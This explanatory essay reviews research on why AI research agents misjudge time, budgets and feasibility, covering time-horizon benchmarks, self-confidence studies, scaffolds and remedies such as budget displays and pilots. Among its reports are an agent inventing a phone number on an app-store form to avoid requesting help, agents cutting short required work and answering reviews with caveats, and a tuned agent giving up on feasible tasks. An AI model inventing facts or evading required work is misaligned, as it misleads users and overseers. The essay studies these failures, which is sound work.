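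The trend is more certain than the exact number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether it did.

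Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes recent progress more impressive than the same multiple would have been a few years ago.

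A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long a person would need for the task, not how long the agent works or how long a user can leave it alone. The test also reveals little about how well agents scope projects, because METR has already decided what the agent should do and what counts as success. In the consent-form study, a task of this kind might be to write the program that assigns participants to a version. Someone else would already have decided to compare two versions, with 50 people each, for $300.

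METR has added more open-ended tasks, and models are improving on those too, though they are still weaker at them than at coding. In one of the new tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Records of real work give much lower figures than METR's benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

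| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting the curve above to these percentages gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are crude, especially at 80%, because each curve is fitted to two figures, both for much longer tasks. But they suggest that agents are quickly improving on long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.

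Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, emphasises the 80% figure and compares it with an estimate for the best models in September, extrapolated from METR's results and a general index of AI capability. The estimated horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam concludes that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of real work.

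The gap is probably real, but part of it comes from how the two measures count success. OpenAI's figures exclude any task in which a person stepped in, even if the agent then finished it. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over a six-month period involved at least one intervention. Critics have also suggested that some assigned tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of them can't be done as described, no agent can succeed on more than 80%.

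Agents' success also varies greatly with the type of work. They completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a trained model for its users. Programmers can test such code for errors and speed, so a task can be hard for agents even when there is a way to check the result.

### How much research has this form

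None of these studies measures what share of research has a usable score, and people disagree about how far the results extend. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of AI capability, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It warns that AI progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

Much of the work inside AI companies consists of improving scores. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Evidence from OpenAI is harder to interpret. eWeek reports that OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, as they used agents more, but they also had much more computing power. The additional experiments also may not have led to more discoveries.

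Even in alignment research, where the agents did well, Chen and colleagues expect two kinds of problem to be harder. Some failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet, or because they were too minor in weaker models to seem worth measuring. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing a single fix could require many long runs. For now, the researchers suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

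Many other fields have scores, but their experiments are expensive. In the consent-form study, the number of quiz questions that participants answer correctly is a good score. But testing 150 wordings on 50 people each, at $3 a person, would cost $22,500. With $300, an agent can test only two wordings, so it has to choose them well before it sees any results.

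## Why agents misjudge what they can carry out

Agents that are trying to improve a score can learn what they can do by trial and error. In most other research they have to judge this in advance, and there are at least seven possible explanations for why they judge badly. They may have learned planning from people, who work under different limits. They may be unable to observe their own speed and spending. They may lose track of the goal during long runs, or their training may have rewarded finished tasks but never good use of a budget. They may be poor judges of research, and waste resources as a result. The cause may also be outside the model, in the scaffold and the tests, or in websites designed to keep bots out.

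Several of these explanations imply that agents don't know their own abilities. Researchers have tested this by asking models how likely they are to succeed.

### Predictions of their own success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked GPT, Claude and Llama models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were somewhat better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

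The researchers then offered each model nine contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it solved the task and lost $1 if it failed. If the chance of success is p, the expected profit in dollars is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so accepting makes sense when p is above 50%. A model that puts its chance at 70% expects to earn 40 cents, but if the true chance is 40%, it will lose 20 cents on average. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but they chose badly because those estimates were too high.

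Some models learned from failure. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half, which was the right share, and its profits rose. It had mostly become more cautious rather than better at identifying the tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 longer software problems that each required changes to several files. One copy of a model did the work, and another estimated the first copy's chance of success at different stages.

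| Model | Actual success | Predicted a quarter of the way through | Predicted three-quarters of the way through | Predicted from the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The models' confidence fell about as much during successful runs as during failed ones (by 46 and 38 percentage points for Opus 4.5), so the drop is weak evidence of growing insight. Their confidence rose again once they saw the finished work. On a task about a browser's dark mode, one estimate before the work began put the chance of success at 45%, because the agent would need the exact name of a setting that it had no way to look up. After reading the finished code, which looked sensible, the model raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed. The copies of the model that made the estimates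 could only read the code, and an agent that can test its own work may judge it better.

Barkan and colleagues questioned agents after every action and found the opposite trend, with the Claude Sonnet models becoming more confident as they worked. The two studies used different models and questions, which may explain the disagreement. Seeing more of the work did not reliably help models tell success from failure in either study. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of agents on long research questions, also finds that uncertainty early in a run can't predict failure. This may be because agents often abandon their first line of search, so early doubts may concern work that no longer matters.

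Newer models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model overestimated its chances of success on command-line tasks, by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rates fell.

Overconfidence helps explain why agents take on projects that are too large. It explains why they stop early with money left only if they also overrate what they have finished. The CRUX agents only partly overrated their work. Their own reviewer was too lenient, according to Kirgis and colleagues, but it still rated their papers as not good enough.

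### Planning habits learned from people

Language models learn from text in which people write plans for other people to carry out. A plan for a psychology experiment usually includes a room, a payment and someone to greet the participants, so a model that writes a typical plan will include them too. Kirgis and colleagues use the same idea to explain why agents leave time unused. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but it doesn't seem to recognise this, perhaps because no human researcher can work that fast.

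This explanation fits well with the AI Village, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 scheduled sessions in rooms that didn't exist. It also fits GPT-5's forecasts of minutes for tasks that took seconds. But if models simply repeated human durations, all their forecasts would be too high. Garikaparthi found that the small model OLMo3-7B predicted 1.8 times the actual time on easy tasks but only 0.4 times on very hard ones. It seems to have given similar answers whatever the task. The newer agents in *AgentTime* forecast much shorter times for themselves than for a skilled professional, so they distinguish the two.

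People's forecasts of their own work usually err in the other direction. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students when they would finish their undergraduate theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Even when asked to assume that everything went as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 48.6 days.

Experienced researchers also miss their targets. *A reinvestigation of recruitment to randomised, controlled, multicenter trials* (Sully, Julious and Nicholl, 2013) reviewed 73 publicly funded British trials. Only 55% recruited as many participants as planned, and 45% needed an extension. But 78% reached at least four-fifths of their target, while the Village's agents reached less than a third of theirs.

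Agents mostly overestimate how long their work will take, whereas they would underestimate it if they had picked up the planning fallacy from people. They also underestimate how many tokens they will use and overrate their chances of success. In other experiments by Buehler and colleagues, people who predicted how long someone else would take tended to guess too high. An agent without experience of its own speed may be in a similar position, but nobody has tested this analogy on agents.

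The students had relevant experience but paid little attention to it and thought mainly about how the work would go this time. Their optimism disappeared when the researchers had them connect past projects to the forecast. Having the right information was therefore not enough for people to forecast accurately either.

### No direct view of speed or spending

A model receives text without any information about how long that text took to produce. Garikaparthi adds that a model couldn't simply learn its speed in training, because the speed isn't fixed. Some companies now sell the same model at more than one speed, and new hardware changes it further. If this missing information were the main problem, giving agents a clock and a spending meter would solve it.

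Giving agents an elapsed-time tool solves part of the problem. In *AgentTime*, agents with this tool could say almost exactly how long they had worked. But the two CRUX agents each spent less than half of their model budget, even though their logs show that they often checked their remaining money and time.

A controlled experiment from Meta shows the same thing. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) told agents throughout the job how many model calls they had used and how many remained. On ProgramBench's program-rebuilding tasks, one agent running on GPT-5.5 used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls, although its score of 63.7% left plenty of room for improvement.

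An agent with a budget meter may know that it has exactly $1,800 left and still have no idea whether spending another $500 would rescue the study. It would have to learn that from experience, and most agents start each project without any.

### Training that rewards finished tasks

Developers train agents partly by giving them tasks with checkable answers and rewarding correct results. The reward usually doesn't depend on whether the agent divided its budget sensibly, and an agent that correctly reports that a task is impossible may get no reward. An agent trained this way could learn to produce something that looks finished and then stop. Developers publish little about their training tasks, so the evidence for this is indirect.

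This explanation can be tested by supplying the missing reward, as Lin and colleagues did with a small model. The model became much better at judging whether it could still finish, but its estimates of amounts improved much less. They conclude that it already had the ability to judge whether it could finish and only needed the right format, and they attribute the remaining errors to limited reasoning.

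The estimates depended heavily on the training examples. After training on ranges 1,000 tokens wide, more than 90% of the model's ranges contained the true token count, but their midpoints were typically off by 170%. After training on narrow ranges, only 26% contained the true count. Some of the error is unavoidable because two runs of the same task can use very different numbers of tokens. These results support the training explanation for yes-or-no judgments, but they don't show whether more training would fix the token estimates.

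Differences between models support the same conclusion. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that GPT-6 Astra adjusted its working time to the request far more than Claude Fable 5.1 did in either scaffold. Since one language model can follow a requested duration closely, the failure isn't inherent to language models. Different training is the most obvious explanation, but the two companies' models differ in other ways too.

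A Salesforce study shows that an agent may recognise a problem and still not respond properly. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) altered ordinary computer tasks to make them impossible. In one, the agent was asked to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The right response was to stop and report the reason. An agent running on GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks but responded correctly in only 26. Some of this gap may be due to the required response format, because the agent had to follow a set procedure for giving up as well as avoid made-up results. But a lack of self-knowledge can't explain the failures in tasks where the agent had already identified the obstacle.

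Even with a scaffold tuned for these tasks, the agent acceptably handled only 44% of the obstacles that appeared partway through, compared with 65% to 97% of those visible earlier. Research obstacles often appear late, as when the Village's agents found that a free survey account allowed only ten responses.

A weakness of the training explanation is that it can account for opposite behaviors. Claude Opus 4.8 left most of its money unspent in the CRUX project, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent all of its money in two days. Either could be a habit from training, but nobody could have predicted which model would do which without knowing how the companies trained them.

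### Goals and rules lost in compaction

Repeated summaries can remove a project's purpose and limits from the agent's record. If this were the main cause of failure, agents would plan well at first and get worse with each summary.

Forgotten rules fit this pattern. The Village's missing conditions may fit it too, since the agents there regularly restart from their own notes. But nobody has compared those notes with the design to see when the conditions disappeared.

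Many bad decisions happen too early for lost context to explain them. The Personas agent in the CRUX study abandoned a 42-hour exploration after five hours. In *R³-Bench*, an agent used its whole budget on one of six problems within ten actions. Kirgis and colleagues found the same failures in both CRUX projects, although forced restarts made one agent lose its context far more often than the other.

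A short record can even help. Dahal and colleagues compared agents that kept their full history with agents whose controller rewrote a brief account of progress after each round of work. The controller, which decides what to do next, could still look up earlier results. The full history sometimes grew to over a million characters, while the brief account usually stayed in the thousands or tens of thousands. The agents with the brief account scored higher in all 12 comparisons at the largest budgets. Their design differed in other ways too, so the short record may not explain the higher scores. But working without the full history clearly didn't ruin the results, provided the agent could look up what it needed.

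### Weak research judgment

An agent may leave money unspent because it can't think of anything worth buying. On this view, poor judgment about research leads to poor use of resources. Kirgis and colleagues favour a version of this explanation, and emphasise that the agents didn't respond creatively when their first ideas failed.

If they are right, agents should do much better when someone else supplies the judgment. Claude Opus 4.8 failed both open-ended CRUX projects but found good training methods in the alignment study, where people had chosen the questions, the tests and the size of each experiment. Extra time should also help little, and in *AgentTime* a much longer request left nearly two-thirds of scores unchanged. Kirgis and colleagues point to a board-game experiment by Epoch AI as further evidence. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could write down lessons after each game,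 but they hadn't improved after 30 attempts.

There is also evidence that models partly have this ability but don't use it. Dahal and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write mathematical proofs and rate its confidence in them. Between a correct and an incorrect proof, it rated the correct one higher 55% of the time, barely better than chance. When the same model reviewed the proofs as controller, its verdicts ranked the correct one higher 88% of the time. How the scaffold uses a model can therefore change how good its judgment appears. However, research designs are harder to judge than proofs, which are either right or wrong.

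Members of the CRUX team disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on their first reading of the evidence. Giving the question and the data to a fresh copy of the model, without any record of the failed attempts, could help settle this. The fresh copy should find a different approach more often than the original if the agents were stuck, but no more often if they lacked creativity. The team has not reported running this test.

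Poor judgment doesn't explain every failure. A model can misjudge how long it worked, or forget a page limit, whatever its skill at research.

### Faults in the scaffold or the test

Before the CRUX runs, two-thirds of the coauthors surveyed said the scaffold's limits might explain a failure. If so, a better scaffold should fix the failure without changing the model.

Dahal and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this. In their scaffold, a controller first assesses what the work has established. It then lists possible next steps without seeing the budget, weighs each against the remaining calls, and assigns the chosen work to other copies of the model. In a simpler scaffold, the same models choose each action in a single step.

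| Model on ProgramBench, 1,200 calls allowed | Simple scaffold | Scaffold with separate planning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 48.7% |

The agents with separate planning used roughly 89% to 101% of their allowed calls (the last jobs could run slightly over the limit). A model that leaves most of its allowance unused in one scaffold can therefore use nearly all of it in another. But the extra calls may improve results only slightly. In the simple scaffold, Opus 4.8 increased its calls from 376 to 768 as its allowance grew, and its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%. With an allowance of 400 calls, separate planning lowered its score to 56.6%, because planning also used calls.

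Other attempts to fix agents through the scaffold have worked less well. Chen and colleagues at Salesforce used an automatic search to improve their agent's scaffold. The best version raised correct responses to impossible tasks from 45% to 94% on the command-line tasks used for tuning. In a similar search on customer-service tasks, the chosen scaffold left correct responses to new impossible tasks at 25%, while success on new feasible tasks fell from 59% to 28%, apparently because the agent had become too ready to give up. Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the CRUX scaffold after their pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none seemed to address the main problems.

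The CRUX rerun in a second scaffold reproduced most of the failures but reversed the spending pattern. The rerun changed both the scaffold and the model, so their effects can't be separated. The most cautious reading is that a scaffold strongly affects when an agent stops but has less effect on whether it chooses good experiments.

Some results may also reflect the test more than the agent, as with the CRUX task, which required a paper. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so its poor result in Epoch AI's test may understate what the underlying model can do.

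### A world built to keep bots out

Websites use CAPTCHAs, phone checks and account bans to stop automated users. If these barriers were the main problem, agents would fail mostly at tasks that depend on outside sites or people, and succeed at other tasks.

Technical barriers explain much of the Village's small sample. The CRUX agents overcame every such barrier except a bug in their scaffold, but their papers were still poor. Agents also misjudge their budgets in tests that involve no websites.

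The barriers and the planning overlap, however. Social media sites have blocked bots for years, and an agent that understood its situation would try to open an account before designing a study that needs 126 volunteers. The agent isn't at fault for being blocked, but relying on access it hasn't tested is a scoping error.

### Which explanation fits which failure

| Failure | Best-supported explanation | What remains uncertain |
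|---|---|---|
| Plans that need rooms, staff or money the agent lacks | Planning habits learned from people | Whether newer models check what they have, or just choose projects that need less |
| Wrong estimates of time already spent | No direct view of the clock | How much compaction adds to the error |
| Continuing with a task that can't succeed | Overconfidence, and training that rarely rewards giving up | How much each contributes |
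| Time or money left unspent | A scaffold that lets the agent stop, combined with training or weak judgment | Whether the agent lacks ideas or has a habit of stopping |
| Broken rules | Compaction for some rules | Whether the agent forgot the rule or gave it little weight |
| Dropping a good idea after a weak test | Weak research judgment | Whether the agent lacks creativity or is stuck on its first conclusion |
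| Too few participants | Barriers against bots | How many a better plan would have recruited |

Training and judgment are the hardest explanations to separate, because both predict that an agent will stop with a mediocre result and money left. To distinguish them, researchers could give an agent an expert's list of worthwhile further experiments and leave its budget and scaffold unchanged. An agent that had stopped for lack of ideas would run the experiments, while one trained into a habit of stopping would probably still finish early. *ResearchGym* did something similar when it gave agents a description of the published method, which helped on only one task. But that tested whether agents could carry out an idea, not whether they would keep working.

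Researchers could test whether an agent forgot a rule or ignored it by asking a copy of the agent, with the same record, to state the rule just before the agent breaks it. If the copy can't, the rule was likely lost in compaction or was too far back in the record. If it can, a better memory won't help. In the stock-trading experiments on goal drift, several models correctly named their goal and still kept stocks that conflicted with it, so at least some failures probably aren't caused by forgetting.

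## Instructions, tools and training that reduce the failures

Researchers have tested few remedies on whole research projects. The best experiments use web searches, small coding tasks or exam questions, so the gains may not carry over to research. But many of the measures take little effort, and a user can apply several before the agent starts.

### A written list of what the agent has and lacks

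The list should cover the agent's money, accounts, hardware and working hours, and the people it may contact. It should also name things the agent might wrongly assume it has, such as a room, a phone or an ethics board. No study has measured how much such a list helps. In the AI Village, the agents did not switch to a feasible survey until Tekofsky and the other organisers suggested a design without payment, confidentiality or ethics approval.

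An agent can draft the list of requirements by asking questions, but the user has to check it. In the Oracle project, Liu and colleagues had a simulated customer open with a vague request, then measured how many of the customer's unstated requirements (up to 17) appeared in the agent's written summary. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 captured about 81%, and the open models captured 42% to 49%. A more detailed opening request didn't reliably help. The weaker models mostly asked too few questions.

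Agents also left 21% of what the customer told them out of their summaries. One Grok 4.7 run captured 82% of the requirements but omitted the limit on response time, which the finished system had to meet. These figures are approximate because an AI judge did the counting, and a human audit agreed with only 71% of its labels on what the summaries captured. Reading the summary takes the user a few minutes. The agent can then test each entry, for example by logging in to every account.

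### A check of the plan

A person or a second model can check the plan against the list of resources by identifying which ones each step uses. If a step needs something that isn't on the list, the plan has a fault. This check takes one model call or a few minutes of reading.

Agents should be able to revise a plan after it is approved. The Oracle project compared agents that had to carry out a fixed plan with agents that could revise their own. In each group, one of four runs met all the targets, but three of the four models built more accurate and faster systems when they could revise. GPT-6.1 Sol's system scored 56% on the main accuracy test with a fixed plan and 72% when it could revise. These are mostly single runs, but they suggest that an approved plan should fix the question, the comparison and the spending limits, and leave the rest open.

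### A pilot that contains every condition

The Village's agents ran a pilot, but all three testers got the same survey and none of them noticed. Chance can hide this fault, because if a survey randomly assigns people to two versions, three testers will all see the same one a quarter of the time even when the assignment works. The pilot should therefore include one deliberate test response for each condition. The agent should also export the test data and run the planned analysis on it, which will fail if nothing in the data records the condition. For a survey with two versions, this takes a few minutes.

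A short dry run can also reveal problems with the agent's settings. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* recommends dry runs for evaluations of this kind. In dry runs for the six-day projects, Kirgis and colleagues found that agents with reasoning switched off skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers. Agents at the maximum reasoning setting often timed out, so the main runs used the next level down.

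### Deciding whether a check is worth its cost

A pilot is worth running if it takes less time than it is likely to save. Suppose a full experiment takes ten hours and a one-hour pilot would catch any fault that could ruin it. If the chance of such a fault is 20%, skipping the pilot wastes two hours on average, so the pilot is worth running. If the chance is 5%, skipping it wastes half an hour on average, which is less time than the pilot takes.

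*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether agents can decide when to gather more information before acting. The method estimates the relevant probabilities separately and puts them in the agent's prompt. In the simplest test, one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can guess immediately or check boxes first, but each check reduces the prize's value.

Suppose three possible answers have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being right. If each check multiplies the prize by 0.9, checking first earns 0.86 of the original prize on average, and guessing immediately earns 0.6. If each check halves the prize, checking first earns at most 0.45 on average, so guessing is better.

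The small model Qwen3-8B followed the researchers' reference strategy in 23% of games without the probabilities and 94% with them. Its average winnings rose from 0.48 to 0.63, compared with 0.65 for the reference strategy. Some of this gain comes from the extra information itself. But with reasoning switched off, the model followed the strategy in only 20% of games even with the probabilities.

The gains were much smaller on more realistic tasks. In one, the agent had to read a data file in an uncertain format, and could test the format first or run its code right away. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to test first every time, even when running the code carried a smaller penalty. Training with estimated probabilities in the prompt taught the agent to adapt to the penalties, but raised its average reward only from 0.259 to 0.268.

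The method depends on good probabilities, and a model's own confidence is a bad source of them. On factual questions, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence was off by about 62 percentage points on average. Ding and colleagues reduced the error to about 3 points by correcting the stated confidence using the model's results on other questions. A user can do roughly the same by recording an agent's predictions and results, then telling the agent how often it has succeeded.

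### Budget displays and BATS

A scaffold can show the agent its remaining budget after every action. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such a display on hard questions that require web research. The agent had separate limits on searches and page visits. It received brief advice at the start on acting with a large or small budget, and then saw how much of each limit it had used. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

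| Agent | Limit per tool | Correct answers | Average searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the display | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| Without the display | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| With the display | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

With the display and a limit of 10, the agent did about as well as it did with no display and a limit of 100, while costing 31% less. At the same limit of 100, the display raised accuracy by one to two percentage points in each of three models.

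A fuller system called BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling) adds planning and checking. The agent keeps a checklist that separates clues for finding possible answers from clues for confirming them. Failed steps stay on the list so the agent doesn't repeat them. When the agent proposes an answer, it checks the answer against every clue. Based on the result and the remaining budget, it then accepts the answer, continues, or switches to another approach. If budget remains, the agent starts a new attempt, and at the end a model picks the best answer.

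With tool-call limits of 100, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 12.6% to 24.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 12.2% to 19.1%, without any training. Some of the gain came from using more tool calls, since a version that stopped at its first confirmed answer scored 18.7% with Gemini. Removing the checking step from that version lowered its score to 15.4%, and removing the planning step lowered it to 17.0%. The extra calls don't explain the whole gain, because BATS also beat a majority vote over repeated runs of the plain agent when both used similar numbers of calls.

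These questions suit BATS because each has one answer and several clues to check it against, which research questions rarely have. The CRUX agents could also see their budgets, so a budget display alone probably won't fix a weak project. But a display adds almost no overhead, and the scaffold can also prompt the agent to judge at each step whether the task is still possible, which Lin and colleagues found could save tokens on failed runs.

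### Keeping the goal and rules in view

Compaction can delete rules, so the scaffold should include the goal and rules in the model's context at every turn. Saving them in a file isn't enough, because agents may not read it. Kozobarich reports that the Village's agents write onboarding guides without pointing new agents to them. In TerraLingua, a simulated world where agents could leave written records, the records preserved information only when later agents used them.

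At every turn of the CRUX rerun, GPT-5.6 Sol read a single file containing nearly all its instructions. It registered its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative result, but its draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices. The file's effect is unknown because the rerun also changed the model and the rest of the scaffold. A short file costs little to reread. A 500-token file adds 500,000 input tokens over 1,000 turns, most of them billed at the reduced price for repeated text.

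### Restarting an agent that stops early

A restart loop checks the budget whenever the agent stops and sends it back to work if enough remains. Some benchmarks have needed such restarts. On PostTrainBench, which asks agents to train small models, the operators prompted GPT-5.5 by hand each time it stopped early. Liu and colleagues automated the prompt, telling the agent that budget remained and that it should explore more sources. With this message alone, accuracy rose and then levelled off, but when the agent also had the budget display, accuracy kept rising.

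In the CRUX rerun, an agent in such a loop ran out of money early, so a loop should reserve enough money for the final experiment and the report. It should also give the agent a specific task, such as answering the most serious objection from a review, because an agent told only to continue may polish its existing work.

### Training models to use a clock

Few users can retrain a model, but training may eventually make some of these tools unnecessary. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, trained Qwen3-8B to check a timer and finish within a limit. They began with about a million examples in which a larger model solved problems under various time limits, along with examples of other tasks. They then used reinforcement learning with this reward for a correct answer on time:

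R = r_f + r + λ sin(πt / 2T)

Here t is the time used, T the limit, r the reward for accuracy, r_f a small reward for finishing on time in the right format, and λ the weight of a bonus for using the available time. A wrong answer given on time earns only r_f, and a late answer earns nothing. The bonus reaches 71% of its maximum at half the limit and 99% at nine-tenths, so the model gains little by working until just before the limit.

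The table shows how often the model finished when it had only three-quarters of the time of an unrestricted run.

| Stage | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | MATH (easier mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 36% | 48% |
| After the examples | 47% | 48% | 56% |
| After reinforcement learning | 53% | 52% | 56% |

The examples produced most of the gain, and the final model still finished late nearly half the time. The time limits were very short, 5.3 seconds in one case. On four machine-learning tasks, which are closer to research, extra time hardly improved the results because the first few rounds of code usually determined the score. A bonus for using time could also encourage padding, but Ma and colleagues didn't test for this.

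For now, a user can choose a model that already follows time limits, such as GPT-6 Astra, and give it an elapsed-time tool like the one Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested.

### Measures that helped little

In the CRUX projects, the agents cut short the required exploration period and answered reviews with caveats instead of new designs. Having Claude Fable 5 rewrite the scaffold didn't help much either.

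A requirement to produce results may be harder for an agent to evade than a requirement to work for a certain number of hours. For example, the agent could be required to test two methods on real data before it starts writing. Each review could also end with a decision to continue, redesign or stop, much like the checking step in BATS. Nobody has tested either change on a project of this kind.

### An illustrative brief for a small survey

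This example brief is invented and has not been tested as a template. The user wants to know whether people find a privacy notice clearer as questions and answers than as ordinary paragraphs.

| Item | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Question | Do people rate the notice as clearer in question-and-answer form (B) than in paragraphs (A)? |
| Design | Everyone reads both versions and rates each from 1 to 7. People born on an odd day of the month see A first, and everyone else sees B first. |
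| You have | An email account, a survey account that accepts 100 responses, and a club secretary who will forward one invitation to 400 members |
| You lack | Money, a phone, a room, social media accounts and an ethics board. Don't promise payment or claim ethics approval. The user has checked which ethics and privacy rules apply. |
| Time | At most ten hours of work, two a day from Monday to Friday. Waiting between sessions doesn't count. |
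| Time plan | Test access, 1 hour; build the survey, 2; pilot, 1; recruit and monitor, 3; analyse and report, 3 |
| Sample | 40 people. If fewer than 20 have replied by Friday, report the study as a pilot. |
| Ask before changing | The two versions, the two ratings and the order rule |
| Finished when | The user has the data, the analysis and one page of findings, including any changes to the plan and the hours used |

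The agent must pass these checks before the secretary sends the invitation:

1. Open the survey link in a browser that isn't logged in to any account.
2. Submit one test response with an odd birth day and one with an even one. The first must show A before B, and the second B before A.
3. Export the data. Each response must have a rating for A, a rating for B and a record of the order.
4. Run the planned analysis on the export, then delete the test responses.
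5. Send the user screenshots of both orders and the exported file, and wait for approval.

The Village's survey would have failed the second check because everyone saw the same questions, and the third because the data didn't record any condition. As a backup, the agent should check that both orders appear among the first ten real responses. If the order rule works, the chance that all ten have the same order is about 0.2%.

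If each person's two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the study can reliably detect a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations with 40 people, or 0.63 with 20. The response rate is the least certain number in the brief, since getting 40 replies from 400 members requires one in ten to answer. Before giving the agent the brief, the user should ask the secretary how many people answered the club's last survey.

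## How to measure scoping and execution

A user who gives an agent a written brief can later compare the finished study with its plan. Most tests of research agents don't allow this comparison, because their designers did most of the planning. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi et al.), for example, supplies everything except the new method, so the agent doesn't have to find a question that fits its budget or check that the data exist.

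A benchmark that specifies the study design doesn't measure how well an agent scopes a project. Suppose it asks two agents to compare two consent forms, with 50 people per form and a $300 budget, and both carry out the study perfectly. They would get the same score even if one would have chosen that design on its own and the other would have planned a study with four wordings and a laboratory.

A final grade can reveal little even when the agent did the planning. AI reviewers rejected both TabPFN papers in the CRUX study, so the verdicts alone don't show that one agent left most of its money unspent while the other ran out early.

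### Open-world evaluations

Another approach is to give an agent a real task and study how it carries it out. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* names this method "open-world evaluation" and lists five typical features, not all of which are required. The agent works in a real setting, with live websites or users. The task would take a person days or weeks. The evaluation includes only a few tasks, often just one. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. The evaluators mostly read the agent's logs instead of calculating an average score.

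The essay argues that benchmarks can overstate or understate a model's ability. Developers can train a model on any task precise enough to score automatically, so a high score may overstate what the model can do elsewhere. An agent may also score low only because it ran into a CAPTCHA.

CRUX's iPhone app project shows that logs can add details a test would miss if it recorded only whether the app was published. The agent built a simple app for breathing exercises and submitted it to Apple in about 45 minutes, then waited ten days for approval. The project cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. The agent spent almost all the rest checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being asked, it gave the checks to subagents and shortened its notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch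 did nothing and the agent had invented a phone number for the review form.

CRUX recommends that evaluators state which ability they are measuring, do dry runs, monitor the agent live, report the cost, and publish the logs with an analysis. They should also record when, why and how people step in. People stepped in five times during the app project. Four were due to Apple's rules or a crash in the scaffold. The agent caused the fifth by losing track of login details it already had.

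Counting interventions can also change how an agent behaves. CRUX told the agent that it would be judged on avoidable requests for help, which may be why it made up a phone number instead of asking for one. An evaluator who counts requests for help should therefore also count invented facts.

The main drawback is small sample size. In one of the essay's examples, Claude agents wrote a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) at a cost of about $20,000, and few groups could afford to repeat that hundreds of times. With only one or two runs, evaluators can't rank models, because results may vary more between runs of the same agent than between agents. Other researchers also can't repeat a run exactly, because websites change.

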